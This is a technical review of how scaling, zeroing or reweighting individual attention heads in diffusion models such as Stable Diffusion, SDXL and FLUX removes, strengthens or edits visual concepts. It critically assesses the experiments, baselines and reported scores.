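Multiplying every token's attention weight by the same factor has no effect if the weights are then renormalised, because the factor cancels. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, left this option out of their experiments for that reason. Multiplying all the *logits* by a small factor does have an effect, and *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) disables heads this way. For example, shrinking logits of 2, 1 and 0 tenfold gives weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The head no longer selects among the tokens, but it still adds their average to the image, so it is less fully disabled than a head whose whole output is set to zero.

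### Which tokens, which heads, which steps

In their test, Park and colleagues multiply the weights of all the semantic tokens by −2. With the prompt "a bowl made of copper", a weakened head subtracts "bowl", "made" and "of" as well as "copper". Zhang and colleagues change only the column of the word they want to suppress. Scaling all the semantic tokens makes the comparison between heads cleaner because every run treats the same words in the same way. If copper disappears sooner in one run than in another, the difference has to come from which heads the experimenters weakened.

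It also makes the intervention strong. If the semantic tokens hold a share s of a region's attention, the weights after scaling sum to 1 − 3s. This sum is zero when s is one third and negative when s is larger. The start and end markers keep their normal weights, so the prompt can still influence the image through them.

Park and colleagues weaken the heads at all 50 denoising steps. Zhang and colleagues apply their safeguard only between 1000 and 400 on the model's noise scale. Intervening from the first step includes the stage when the layout settles, so it may change the picture's composition as well as the target concept.

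The formula for the new output is exact only for one layer at one step, because the scaling changes the image features that later layers and steps receive.

### Weakening heads in order of relevance

In ordered weakening, Park and colleagues rank the heads by a concept's HRV and weaken them one after another, leaving each one weakened. One run starts with the most relevant head and another with the least relevant. If the ranking identifies heads that matter for the concept, the concept should disappear sooner in the run that starts with the most relevant head.

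In a Stable Diffusion 1.4 image of a copper object, weakening the 11 heads most relevant to material, out of 128, removed the copper. When the least relevant heads were weakened first, the copper stayed visible until 71 had been weakened. In SDXL, which has 1,300 heads, weakening the 211 heads most relevant to furniture removed a sofa, but starting with the least relevant heads, it took 711.

Those examples are single images, but the paper shows 33 more for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 45 for SDXL. For nine concepts, it also plots CLIP scores that compare each image with the concept word in its prompt. Each point on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 curves averages 30 to 150 images. For colour, the 150 images cover ten colours, five objects and three seeds. The scores fell sooner when the most relevant heads were suppressed first.

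For five of the nine concepts, none of the test words were used to build the HRV. The test words for material, for example, included "copper", "jade" and "basalt". The ranking therefore carries over to materials beyond the ten words used to build the vector.

The run that starts with the least relevant heads is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues point out that heads that matter little for one concept may matter a lot for another, so the picture can change greatly while the copper stays. The copper also disappeared eventually in that run, while the 57 highest-ranked heads were still untouched. The lower-ranked heads may carry some information about material too, or a factor of −2 in 71 heads may damage the image enough in general to remove the copper. The CLIP curves can't distinguish between these explanations, because the score for "copper" falls both when a copper bowl turns into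 a clay one and when the bowl stops being recognisable. A second curve for the word "bowl" would help.

Two SDXL examples come closer to properly testing whether the heads are specific to a concept. Park and colleagues added a new concept, physical and chemical processes, with five words such as "melting" and "rusting", and rebuilt the HRVs. They then used the prompt "a plastic car melting" and weakened the model's heads in two different orders. The melting disappeared before the car when they started with the heads most relevant to processes, and after it when they started with the heads most relevant to vehicles.

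General damage can't easily explain this reversal, since both runs use the same prompt and factor. Weakening the process heads also affected the plastic early on, so the separation was not perfect. With "a metal chair rusting", the rust disappeared before the metal. Two prompts are very few, but this design is a better test than the copper example, and it would be easy to repeat for every pair of the 34 concepts.

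### Comparing with random orders

Weakening the heads in any order eventually removes the concept, so Park and colleagues also measured how far apart two curves would be by chance. They weakened the 128 heads in a random order, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two CLIP curves. A positive area means the concept lasted longer in the reverse run. Since the reverse of a random order is also random, the area should average about zero. They did this three times for each of six concepts.

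| Concept | HRV order | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 | Mean of the random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 6.63 | −1.94 | 5.85 | 1.68 | 1.86 |
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 4.29 | 0.14 | −3.61 | 0.27 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | −5.48 | 8.38 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −1.81 | −1.89 | 2.20 | −0.50 |
| Colour | 7.33 | −1.83 | −3.39 | 5.33 | 0.04 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 3.02 | 0.19 | −2.91 | 0.10 |
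| Average | 10.12 | −0.63 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The HRV order averages 10.12, against 0.62 for the random orders, and it beats all three random orders on all six concepts. By chance, this would happen one time in four for a single concept and about once in 4,000 for all six if the concepts were independent, which they may not quite be.

The evidence is weaker for individual concepts than for the averages. One random order scored 5.85 on material, close to the HRV's 6.63, and another scored 5.33 on colour, against the HRV's 7.33. Three random orders are too few to show how unusual a score of 6.63 is. The evidence is clearest for geometric patterns, where the HRV scored 14.75 and the best random order scored 4.29. The copper bowl is a good illustration, but it belongs to the concept with the lowest HRV score of the six.

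A random order is also a fairly weak baseline. Some layers may affect the picture more than others regardless of the concept, and a ranking that happened to put their heads first would beat random orders even if it had nothing to do with materials. A stricter control would be to weaken the heads for animals and check what happens to copper. The melting car is an informal version of this test.

Wu and Summa's work on Stable Diffusion 3 shows why a test needs both a control and a measure of the concept itself. They masked the most-attended position in one layer and, as a control, masked a random position instead. Masking the most-attended position changed the picture over six times as much (LPIPS of 0.347 against 0.053), but the images still matched their prompts about equally well by CLIP score. Someone who looked only at how much the picture changed would have wrongly concluded that the position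 was essential to the prompt's meaning.

They also point out that because the prompt, seed and settings stay fixed, the intervention must have caused any change. If the measured outcome doesn't change, the component wasn't necessary for it. In ordered weakening, then, subtracting the words in 11 heads did cause the copper to disappear from that picture. This doesn't show that those heads deal only with material, or that adding to their attention would make a bowl look more like copper.

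### What the size of the factor does

Park and colleagues took the value −2 from the bottom of the re-weighting range in Prompt-to-Prompt. To see how much this choice matters, they repeated ordered rescaling with other factors on "an orange rose", using the heads for colour, and "photo of grapes", using the heads for fruits and vegetables. Factors above 1 changed little. Weakening was effective with factors below 0, and the effect grew as the factor became more negative.

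They suggest that strengthening had little effect because the concept was already in the picture, which is plausible, since an orange rose can only get so orange. But part of the asymmetry may come from the factors used. Scaling by r changes the head's output by (r − 1) times the word's contribution, so a factor of 2 adds one copy of that contribution and a factor of −2 subtracts three. Strengthening by the same amount as −2 suppresses would take a factor of 4.

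| Factor | Copies of the word's contribution left in the output | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | 3 |

It is more puzzling that weakening worked only when r was negative. At r = 0 the heads take nothing from the words, so if those heads were the only route for "orange", the colour should already disappear. Since it doesn't, the colour may also arrive another way. The obvious candidates are the end markers, which this test never scales and whose vectors can carry the meaning of the whole prompt. If they also supply "orange", subtracting the word twice over could cancel their contribution too. Two example prompts are too few to establish this explanation, but scaling the markers along with the words would test it directly.

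When a concept disappears under a negative factor, it is therefore unclear what that shows, because the factor both removes the head's information and adds its opposite. Suppose the value vector for "copper" points in some direction in the image features. Subtracting it once leaves the later layers without that information. Subtracting it twice pushes the features the other way, and the model may then draw something actively unlike copper. A head could have this effect even if the model never needed it to draw copper.

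Another problem is that scaling a head's attention by −2 produces outputs that never occurred in training, when the weights were positive and summed to one. Researchers who study language models face a milder form of this problem when they set heads to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a common remedy, mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset and so keeps the activations closer to normal.

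A head's output can be split into its usual average and what the present input adds. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the second, according to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models. The study still uses zeroing, but treats a large effect as evidence that removing the head entirely harms the model's performance, not as a faithful measure of the head's ordinary role. That caution applies even more to scaling a head by −2. For the copper bowl, a gentler test would replace what each head takes from "copper" with its average over many materials. If the bowl then stopped looking like copper but remained a plausible bowl, the case that those heads control the concept would be much stronger.

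### Zeroing one word in FLUX

In their test on FLUX.1-dev, Zhang and colleagues set attention to zero instead of scaling it by a negative factor. They rank the 1,368 heads by sensitivity to the word "nude" and zero the image's attention to that word in more and more of them. In the example they show, doing this in the most sensitive 5% of heads, about 68, removed the nudity completely. When they started with the least sensitive heads, the image was still unsafe after they had zeroed 99% of them, which left only about 14 heads that could pass the word to the image.

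Cutting the word "nude" out of 68 heads made the image safe, so the word must have mattered in this case. Prompts for nude figures often contain other suggestive words, which might have kept the image unsafe even if no head attended to "nude". Since removing the word did make the image safe, the 14 heads that remained in the other run were apparently enough to convey it.

Sensitivity, which is used to rank the heads, measures attention to the word and is concentrated in a few heads, so zeroing those heads removes most of the attention to the word. The concept might then disappear because too little information about the word reaches the image, regardless of which heads were zeroed. Removing the same amount of attention from a different set of heads would test whether the choice of heads matters. HRVs have less of this problem because they rank heads by which concept receives the most attention,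 not by how much attention the word receives.

Zhang and colleagues say that the test "empirically confirms" that a sparse subset of heads controls a concept. The test supports this for one image but doesn't measure how often it holds across many prompts. The rest of their evidence on suppression comes from the full safeguard, which chooses tokens and adjusts logits in a more complicated way.

The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiments on Qwen-Image, where the heads that paid the most attention to the prompt's words were less important than the others. But the interventions differed. Zhang and colleagues cut one word and left the rest of the head's activity intact, while Li and colleagues replaced or switched off whole heads, including what those heads do among image regions. A head may be the main way one word affects the picture without being needed for the rest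 of it.

### Testing one head at a time

Ordered weakening changes many heads at once, so it doesn't show which of the 11 removed the copper. In smaller models, researchers can test every head separately and count the results. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined how a model places objects in relation to one another. Removing one head's attention to the relation words lowered the share of images with the right relation from 67% to 33%, while doing the same to other heads had negligible effects. Removing a different head's attention to the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%.

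Li and Wang, in *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, found something similar in a model with 36 cross-attention heads, using about 1,000 synthetic prompts. Zeroing a single head in the first layer reduced spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. They also found that this head turns a relation word into a directional pattern over an 8 × 8 grid of image regions and writes that pattern into the image features, which helps explain why accuracy dropped.

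These are better tests of control than the copper bowl or the single FLUX example because they measure accuracy over many images, compare each head with all the others, and scale by zero rather than by a negative factor. But Li and Wang's model is tiny and draws controlled scenes of objects, and spatial relations are a narrow task. Removing copper took 11 heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and removing a sofa took 211 in SDXL.

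Even within one model, some behaviours depend on few heads and others on many. *Dominant vs. Dominated* compares memorisation, where a model reproduces training images, with cases where one concept in a prompt crowds another out of the picture. Memorisation tended to depend on a small set of heads, whereas crowding-out involved more heads. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, disabling two or three heads instead of one rarely restored the missing concept and mostly degraded the images.

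## Strengthening a concept while an image is generated

Ordered weakening showed that subtracting words in the right heads can remove a concept from a picture. Strengthening the words in those heads has much less effect when the concept is already there, as with the orange rose. It is more useful when the model gets the prompt wrong, for example by drawing lavender flowers when the user asked for a lavender-coloured vase. Park and colleagues tested strengthening in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ambiguous words and on objects that the model leaves out. They also used it for editing, where the rest of the picture has to stay the same.

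### Two ways to set the factors

Both of their methods rescale the attention to one chosen word, using a different factor for each of the 128 heads. With "A vase in lavender color", they rescale only the "lavender" column in each head's attention map. Ordered weakening, by contrast, scaled every semantic token.

Concept strengthening takes the factors straight from the HRV of the concept the user wants, here colour. A head with an HRV entry of 2.4 multiplies its attention to "lavender" by 2.4. Concept adjusting also needs a concept to avoid, here plants, and sets the factor for head h to

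r_h = 2 · d_h − u_h

where d_h and u_h are the head's entries in the HRVs of the desired and undesired concepts. Here is the calculation for an invented model with four heads:

| Head | Desired concept (also the strengthening factor) | Undesired concept | Adjusting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

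The average factor stays at 1 in both methods, so the name "strengthening" is a little misleading. In the example, attention to "lavender" more than doubles in head 1, but falls to 40% of its original value in head 3 and to zero in head 4. The word's overall effect on the picture can still grow or shrink, because some heads attend to it more than others.

The adjusting factor also equals d_h + (d_h − u_h), which is the strengthening factor plus the difference between the head's desired and undesired entries. A head equally relevant to both concepts therefore keeps its strengthening factor. When the undesired entry is more than twice the desired one, the factor is negative and the head subtracts the word instead of adding it.

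Separate factors for each head could help with ambiguous words. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, trace the problem with these words to CLIP, which represents each one as a sum of vectors for its different meanings. Doubling the attention to "lavender" in every head would then strengthen both the colour and the flower. But each head applies its own projections to the word's vector, so one head may pass on mostly the colour and another mostly the flower. The "mouse" example from Park and colleagues, in which the heads for animals and for electronics attended to different objects, fits this explanation.

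### Words with two meanings

Park and colleagues chose ten prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 often misreads, and set the target word and the two concepts for each by hand. Seven involve a colour that shares its name with a plant or fruit, such as "lavender", "olive" or "plum". The other three are "An Apple device on a table" (brand logos, not fruits and vegetables), "A crane flying over a grass field" (animals, not tools) and "A single rusted nut" (tools, not food). They ran each prompt with ten seeds, producing 100 images from the ordinary model and 100 with concept adjusting.

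Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five images at a time and counted how many showed the intended meaning without the other meaning, so a purple vase full of lavender flowers would count as a misreading. Park and colleagues excluded raters who failed a check question, which left 36. Each rated 60 images from three of the ten prompts, so about 11 people rated the images for each prompt.

By this measure, the ordinary model misread the word in 63.0% of images, and concept adjusting reduced the rate to 15.9%. The strict scoring makes this result more convincing, because the method can't score well just by deleting the flower. For "nut", concept adjusting removed the food but failed to draw the metal part.

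The 63.0% applies to prompts that Park and colleagues picked because they fail, so it is weak evidence of how often the model misreads ordinary prompts. Since seven of the ten prompts use colour names, the result is mainly evidence about separating colours from plants and fruits.

Concept strengthening alone fixed some prompts but not others. Park and colleagues show one example of each, and concept adjusting worked on both. They suggest that the unwanted meaning is sometimes too strong to disappear unless the method explicitly steers away from it.

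The arithmetic supports this. For a head with HRV entries of 1.5 for colour and 2.5 for plants, strengthening uses a factor of 1.5, which also amplifies the head's contribution to the flower, while adjusting uses 2 × 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.5. Because HRV entries can't be negative, strengthening can at most remove the word from a head. Adjusting can produce negative factors, and weakening worked only with negative factors in the tests on the orange rose.

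It is less clear how much of the gain comes from treating the heads separately. Tahir and Memon (2026), in *Attribute-Conditioned Attention Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried a much less selective method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added an attribute such as "cartoon" to the prompt and multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by one factor (2 for "cartoon"). This amplifies every token in the prompt, not just the attribute.

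Images made with concept adjusting had an average CLIP score of 0.316, against 0.319 for the unmodified model, and a factor of 3 produced visible artefacts. People in a small survey covering five prompts still chose the adjusted images most often. Park and colleagues' raters compared concept adjusting only with the unmodified model. A closer comparison would be with a model that multiplies the cross-attention activations for "lavender" by the same factor in every head.

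SDXL had less trouble with the ten prompts. Nearly all of its 100 images showed the intended meaning, but about 35 also showed the unwanted one. For "A rose-colored vase", nine of the ten images included a rose. Concept adjusting kept the flowers out, though the rose colour tended to spread across the picture.

Doubled meanings are fairly rare across a broader set of ambiguous words. Kaskov and colleagues prompted eleven models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, with 171 single words such as "bark" and "palm", and made 50 images per word with each model. Human annotators found two meanings together in only about 5% of the images, and the rate did not correlate with model size. The 5% isn't comparable with the 63.0%, because a one-word prompt doesn't specify which meaning the user wants. Kaskov and colleagues also left out words like "orange", since the colour and the fruit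 are hard to separate in a picture.

They reduced doubling by having a language model expand the prompt, though they tried this only on PixArt-α. This method doesn't require access to the network's internal values. A user can also ask for "a pale purple vase", so concept adjusting is most useful when rewording doesn't work or the prompt can't be changed.

### Objects that go missing

Given the prompt "a lion and a frog", Stable Diffusion may draw only the lion. *Attend-and-Excite* calls this catastrophic neglect and treats it as a lack of attention: if no image region attends strongly to "frog", the frog won't appear. The method corrects this during generation by changing the latent, as follows:

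1. Run the network on the current latent and average the cross-attention maps over all heads in the layers that use a 16 × 16 grid.
2. Leave out the start marker, which always draws a lot of attention, and apply a softmax to the remaining tokens.
3. Smooth the map for each subject, so that a single stray region doesn't count as an object, and take its highest value.
4. Subtract each subject's highest value from 1, and use the largest result as the loss.
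5. Shift the latent slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then carry on denoising.

Suppose the highest attention values are 0.7 for "lion" and 0.2 for "frog". Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.3 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and the shift strengthens attention to "frog". At a later step, the shift may strengthen attention to "lion" instead. At three points, the method repeats the shift until every subject reaches a minimum value. This minimum rises gradually from 0.05 to 0.8 because too many shifts can make the image incoherent.

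The shifts stop after 25 of the 50 steps because objects no longer move after that. In *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends*, Kim (2026) switched to a different prompt partway through generation and found that the new prompt affected the image only if the switch came in the early steps. In SDXL, the picture was about 90% committed to the original prompt by the midpoint. Strengthening a word late in generation probably has little effect for the same reason.

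Park and colleagues changed only how *Attend-and-Excite* averages attention maps. They first weighted the maps by HRV entries, so that the heads most relevant to the concept counted for more. This weighting changes the measurement that determines how to shift the latent, whereas with "lavender" the HRV multiplied the attention that carries the word into the image. This change therefore tests whether HRVs identify informative heads, more than whether amplifying those heads makes a concept appear.

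They used 12 animals and 10 colours in two types of prompt. The first type names two animals, as in "a dog and a frog" (66 prompts), and the second gives each animal a colour (150 prompts). With 30 seeds per prompt, each method produced 6,480 images. Three automatic measures scored them:

- the CLIP score for the whole prompt
- the lower of the two CLIP scores when each animal is scored separately, which should fall if one is missing
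- the similarity between the prompt and a caption written by another model, BLIP-2.

| Prompt type and measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attend-and-Excite | With HRV weighting | Gain over Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals, whole prompt | 0.3000 | 0.3544 | 0.3702 | 4.5% |
| Two animals, weaker animal | 0.1611 | 0.2017 | 0.2078 | 3.0% |
| Two animals, caption | 0.5934 | 0.7049 | 0.7491 | 6.3% |
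| Two coloured animals, whole prompt | 0.3420 | 0.3883 | 0.3971 | 2.3% |
| Two coloured animals, weaker animal | 0.1458 | 0.1972 | 0.2073 | 5.1% |
| Two coloured animals, caption | 0.5633 | 0.6373 | 0.6580 | 3.2% |

The HRV weighting improved every score by 2.3% to 6.3%. *Attend-and-Excite* itself accounts for most of the gain over plain Stable Diffusion, and the weighting adds a further 15% to 40% of the gain from that method. On the coloured animals, the weighted version also beat SynGen, a method designed to match attributes to objects, by 2.8% to 5.8%.

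These percentages are changes in similarity scores, so they don't show how many more images contain both animals. A count by human raters, like the one for ambiguous words, would show that. Repeating the test with the HRV for an unrelated concept, such as furniture, would also help. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from weighting the heads unevenly, not from their relevance to animals.

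*Attend-and-Excite* assumes that more attention to a word makes its object more likely to appear. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) found that attention and appearance were correlated in newer models, even for things that a prompt mentions but doesn't request. The rate at which these things appeared rose from 0.44 at the lowest share of attention to their words to 0.77 at the highest in FLUX.1-dev, from 0.59 to 0.92 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 0.68 to 0.88 in Qwen-Image. A method that boosts every noun could therefore add objects that the user mentioned but didn't want.

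### Amplifying what a head does

Ahn and colleagues strengthen visual qualities by spoiling chosen heads with an identity matrix and steering away from the result. At each step, the sampler combines the usual noise prediction, ε, with a second one that the model makes with those heads spoiled, ε_spoiled:

ε_guided = ε + w · (ε − ε_spoiled)

The difference in brackets is what the head's normal attention adds to the prediction, and w sets how much to amplify it. If the difference at some point in the latent is 0.02 and w is 3, the guided prediction moves a further 0.06 in the same direction. So if disrupting a head's attention makes the picture lighter, guidance with that head should make it darker.

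In Stable Diffusion 3, Ahn and colleagues also combined the effects of single heads, such as darkness, shadow and shearing (a slant). Pairing the shearing head with a lighting head from layer 1 produced both changes in one image, and combining several darkening heads made the image even darker.

To find heads for a particular style, Ahn and colleagues ran the HeadHunter search over the model's 576 heads. They used five prompts that describe the style and some content, and kept three heads per round. Five rounds give 15 heads and require 14,250 trial images. They say a search takes about three hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

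For general image quality, they selected 24 heads in a single round with 20 prompts. On 1,000 prompts from the MS COCO image collection, spoiling just six of these heads matched or beat the best FID from spoiling a whole layer.

The heads chosen for styles were tested with 50 unseen descriptions to see whether they work on new content. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are models trained on human preferences between images, and the aesthetic score measures visual appeal. Higher scores are better for all four.

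| Guidance (strength w) | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.66 | 5.37 | 0.2147 | −0.591 |
| Classifier-free (3) | 20.87 | 5.71 | 0.2924 | 0.844 |
| Classifier-free (6) | 20.92 | 5.80 | 0.3046 | 1.063 |
| HeadHunter (3) | 20.70 | 5.92 | 0.2901 | 0.470 |
| Classifier-free (3) and HeadHunter (3) | 20.92 | 5.93 | 0.3036 | 0.845 |

HeadHunter improved every score over no guidance, but it beat classifier-free guidance only on the aesthetic score. Combining the two gave the highest aesthetic score, but stronger classifier-free guidance alone did as well or better on the other three scores.

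None of the four separately measures how strongly an image shows the requested style. The evidence for style strength consists of example pictures, in which HeadHunter made golden-hour sunlight redder and line drawings plainer than classifier-free guidance did. The examples are persuasive for those styles, but they don't show how often the method works.

Spoiling too many heads leads to oversaturated or oversimplified pictures. Ahn and colleagues therefore also blend the original map A with the identity matrix I:

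A_soft = (1 − u) · A + u · I

At u = 0 the head is intact, and at u = 1 it is fully spoiled. In the examples, reducing u from 1 to 0.5 removed artefacts while keeping the style.

### Which attention each method changes

Concept strengthening and adjusting act on cross-attention and directly change only one word's contribution to the image. Ahn and colleagues replace a head's whole joint-attention map, which includes attention among image regions. Earlier U-Net versions of the technique perturb self-attention, which doesn't involve the prompt's words.

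Guidance with a head may therefore darken a picture because of how its regions share information about light, not how they respond to a word such as "night". This makes the method useful for qualities the prompt doesn't name, but a user can't direct it at a particular word. Its success is also only weak evidence that scaling attention to a word in the same head would have a similar effect.

Kim's own guidance method acts on the prompt as a whole. It compares normal attention with a sparser version that gives weight to fewer tokens, and exaggerates part of the difference. Kim applies this to cross-attention, or to the image-to-text part of joint attention, because making self-attention sparse degrades the image. The comparison happens inside each attention layer, so it avoids the second prediction that Ahn and colleagues' method needs at every step, and adds as little as 2% to generation time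 in diffusion transformers. But it doesn't select heads by concept, so it can't favour the colour lavender over the flower.

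## Changing one attribute while keeping the rest of the image

A user who likes a generated picture of a blue car may want the same car, in the same place, in red. When the prompt changes from "a blue car" to "a red car", Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the layout by copying attention maps from the first run into the second, but the copied maps can interfere with the colour change. Park and colleagues used their HRVs to modify the copying rule and called the result P2P-HRV.

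### The copying rule, case by case

For the first τ steps, Prompt-to-Prompt uses the blue run's maps for every token of the new prompt, and after that the red run uses its own. During those first steps, each image region therefore draws from "red" exactly as much as it drew from "blue" in the other run. Park and colleagues argue that the weights for "blue" can get in the way of the colour change, so P2P-HRV treats the edited word separately:

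| Steps | Token | Weights the red run uses in head h |
|---|---|---|
| First τ | "red" | its own weights for "red", multiplied by c_h |
| First τ | all others | copied from the blue run |
| The rest | all | its own, unchanged |

The factor c_h is the head's entry in the HRV for colour, as in concept strengthening. Suppose that, in one head, a region gives "blue" a weight of 0.3 in the blue run and "red" a weight of 0.2 in the red run. Prompt-to-Prompt gives "red" the 0.3 from the blue run. P2P-HRV instead multiplies the 0.2 from the red run by the head's entry, which gives 0.48 if the entry is 2.4 and 0.08 if it is 0.4. The other tokens keep the 0.7 they had in the blue run, so the region's weights add to 1.18 or 0.78 instead of 1.

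The strengthening stops when the copying stops. This probably costs little, since a word has most influence on the picture in the early steps.

### Tests on five kinds of attribute

Park and colleagues tested three attributes of objects (colour, material and geometric pattern) and two of whole images (style and weather). For colour, they produced 500 edited images by combining ten colour changes, five objects and ten seeds. They also produced 500 each for material, pattern and style, and 250 for weather.

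Across the five attributes, P2P-HRV's CLIP scores were 2.32% to 11.79% higher than those of the best earlier methods. The comparison covered five other editors: Prompt-to-Prompt, SDEdit (which adds noise to the source image and denoises it under the new prompt), Plug-and-Play (which reuses the model's internal features from the source), and two attention-based methods, MasaCtrl and FPE.

For style and weather, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared two edits of the same image, one from P2P-HRV and one from another method. They picked the edit they thought better matched the description while keeping the essential details of the source. The preference columns below give the number of votes for each other method per 100 votes for P2P-HRV.

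| Method | Style, CLIP | Style, preference | Weather, CLIP | Weather, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2P-HRV | 0.3424 | 100 | 0.3348 | 100 |
| Plug-and-Play | 0.3286 | 41.9 | 0.3046 | 35.0 |
| FPE | 0.3236 | 25.7 | 0.2962 | 35.5 |
| SDEdit (strength 0.7) | 0.3217 | 15.8 | 0.2908 | 39.5 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.3120 | 30.6 | 0.2788 | 33.9 |
| MasaCtrl | 0.2722 | – | 0.2524 | – |

P2P-HRV won about 70% of the votes for style and 72% for weather against its closest competitor, excluding "cannot determine" answers. The human votes matter because a method that amplifies the edited word could raise the CLIP score just by overdoing the effect. But the votes come from only 28 raters for style and 35 for weather, and cover one seed for each of 50 style edits and 25 weather edits. Raters also judged the strength of the edit and the preservation of the image in a single question, so the votes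 don't show which of the two made them prefer P2P-HRV.

For the object attributes, Park and colleagues automatically measured how well each edit preserved the background. A segmentation model removes the object from the source and edited images, and DINOv2, an image-recognition network, turns each remaining background into a vector. The BG-DINO score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. On colour, material and pattern, no other method beat P2P-HRV on either CLIP or BG-DINO without doing worse on the other.

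BG-DINO excludes the object, so a car recoloured red could still get a perfect score if its bonnet and wheels also changed. This is a serious gap for someone who wants the same car in another colour. In the example images, the objects often keep their shape, but no reported score measures this.

The colour test is also weak evidence about new words, because its ten colours are the same ones Park and colleagues used to build the colour HRV. The material test is more demanding because it includes several words, such as "jade", "granite" and "basalt", that they did not use to build the HRV.

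### The trade-off from copying self-attention

Copying the source image's self-attention maps as well helps preserve its structure. In both versions of Prompt-to-Prompt, the user can set a replacement rate, the share of steps, counted from the start, in which the edited run uses these maps. With 50 steps, a rate of 0.4 covers the first 20 and a rate of 0.9 covers the first 45. A higher rate keeps more of the source but makes the result match the new prompt less well.

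In all the comparisons above, Park and colleagues ran Prompt-to-Prompt at 0.4 and P2P-HRV at 0.9 because each method struck a reasonable balance at that setting. P2P-HRV's higher setting puts it at a disadvantage on the CLIP score, which makes its lead there more convincing. The higher setting also helps it preserve the background, so some of that result may come from the extra copying.

They also tried both methods on the colour edits at rates from 0 to 1. P2P-HRV matched the new prompt considerably better at every rate, so its advantage on colour doesn't depend on the choice of 0.4 and 0.9. They didn't repeat this sweep for the other four attributes.

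It is less clear that the choice of heads explains the advantage. Unlike Prompt-to-Prompt, P2P-HRV does not copy the edited word's map, and it also multiplies that map by the HRV. Setting every c_h to 1 would remove only the effect of the multiplication. Park and colleagues describe this version as a step toward their own method but report no scores for it, so leaving the map uncopied might by itself account for much of the gain.

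### What a real photograph adds

All the source images in these tests came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the editor had the starting noise, the prompt and every attention map. A photograph comes with none of these, so someone has to write a caption for it and then estimate the starting noise that would have led the model to produce it, a step called inversion.

Shin and colleagues report results for ordinary Prompt-to-Prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two inversion methods, using PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images with editing tasks. The LPIPS distance between the old and new backgrounds was 0.208 with DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards, and 0.054 with a more advanced method. The match with the new prompt hardly changed. For photographs, the choice of inversion method can therefore affect preservation more than the changes to the attention maps do. P2P-HRV would face the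 same problem, since it needs the same maps from the source.

### Copying maps in joint attention

Prompt-to-Prompt also requires matching each token in the new prompt to its counterpart in the old one. The words in "a blue car" and "a red car" match one to one. But the T5 text encoder used with FLUX splits "panda" into three tokens and keeps "dragon" as one, so if an edit swaps one word for the other, a copied map would pair weights with the wrong words. The mismatch gets worse as the prompts become longer and less alike.

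Shin and colleagues solved this by copying only the image tokens' queries and keys, usually for the first 20% of the steps. The text tokens keep the queries, keys and values of the new prompt, so nobody has to match words. They compared this with two simple alternatives on 60 pairs of prompts, and these are the results for FLUX.1-dev:

| Method | LPIPS from the source | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
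| Same seed, new prompt | 0.579 | 0.359 |
| Switching prompts after 20% of the steps | 0.251 | 0.311 |
| Copying image queries and keys | 0.369 | 0.339 |

Their method falls between the two alternatives on both measures, as a good editor should if the first changes too much and the second too little. A user can also restrict the edit to part of the picture with a mask made from the attention to the edited word. On photographs, raising the mask's threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the background's LPIPS from 0.204 to 0.126, but the edited area matched the prompt less well.

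This approach treats every head alike.

### HeadRouter

HeadRouter, by Xu and colleagues, works on FLUX.1-dev and gives each head its own strength. This depends on the head's score d_h, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how much the new prompt changes the head's output. As the model generates the edited image, HeadRouter multiplies that output by

w_h = 1 + g · σ(k · (d_h − c))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number g sets the largest possible increase, k sets how sharply the factor rises, and c sets where it rises. With invented settings of g = 1, k = 10 and c = 0.5, a head with a score of 0.57 gets a factor of 1.67. The head that differs most gets 1.99, and the one that differs least gets 1.01. (At one point the paper describes the heads with *low* scores as the ones to emphasise, but its formula does the opposite.)

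The factor never falls below 1, so HeadRouter can't suppress the old attribute as concept adjusting can. The factor also scales the head's entire output, including the information passed between image regions. Amplifying a head that helps turn the car red may therefore also change the car's shape.

Two further steps strengthen the new prompt's influence. One increases the attention weights of the image regions that respond most to the prompt. The other carries text information from each block into the next, because Xu and colleagues found that this influence fades in deeper blocks.

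HeadRouter was compared with seven other editors on PIE-Bench and the 120-entry TEDBench++. Five use older U-Net models, so the fairest comparison is with RF-Inversion, an inversion and editing method for models such as FLUX. HeadRouter itself uses RF-Inversion to invert the source image.

| Measure | RF-Inversion | HeadRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the source (DINO, higher is better) | 0.9029 | 0.9194 |
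| Match with the prompt (CLIP, higher is better) | 0.3098 | 0.3203 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.2262 | 0.2103 |

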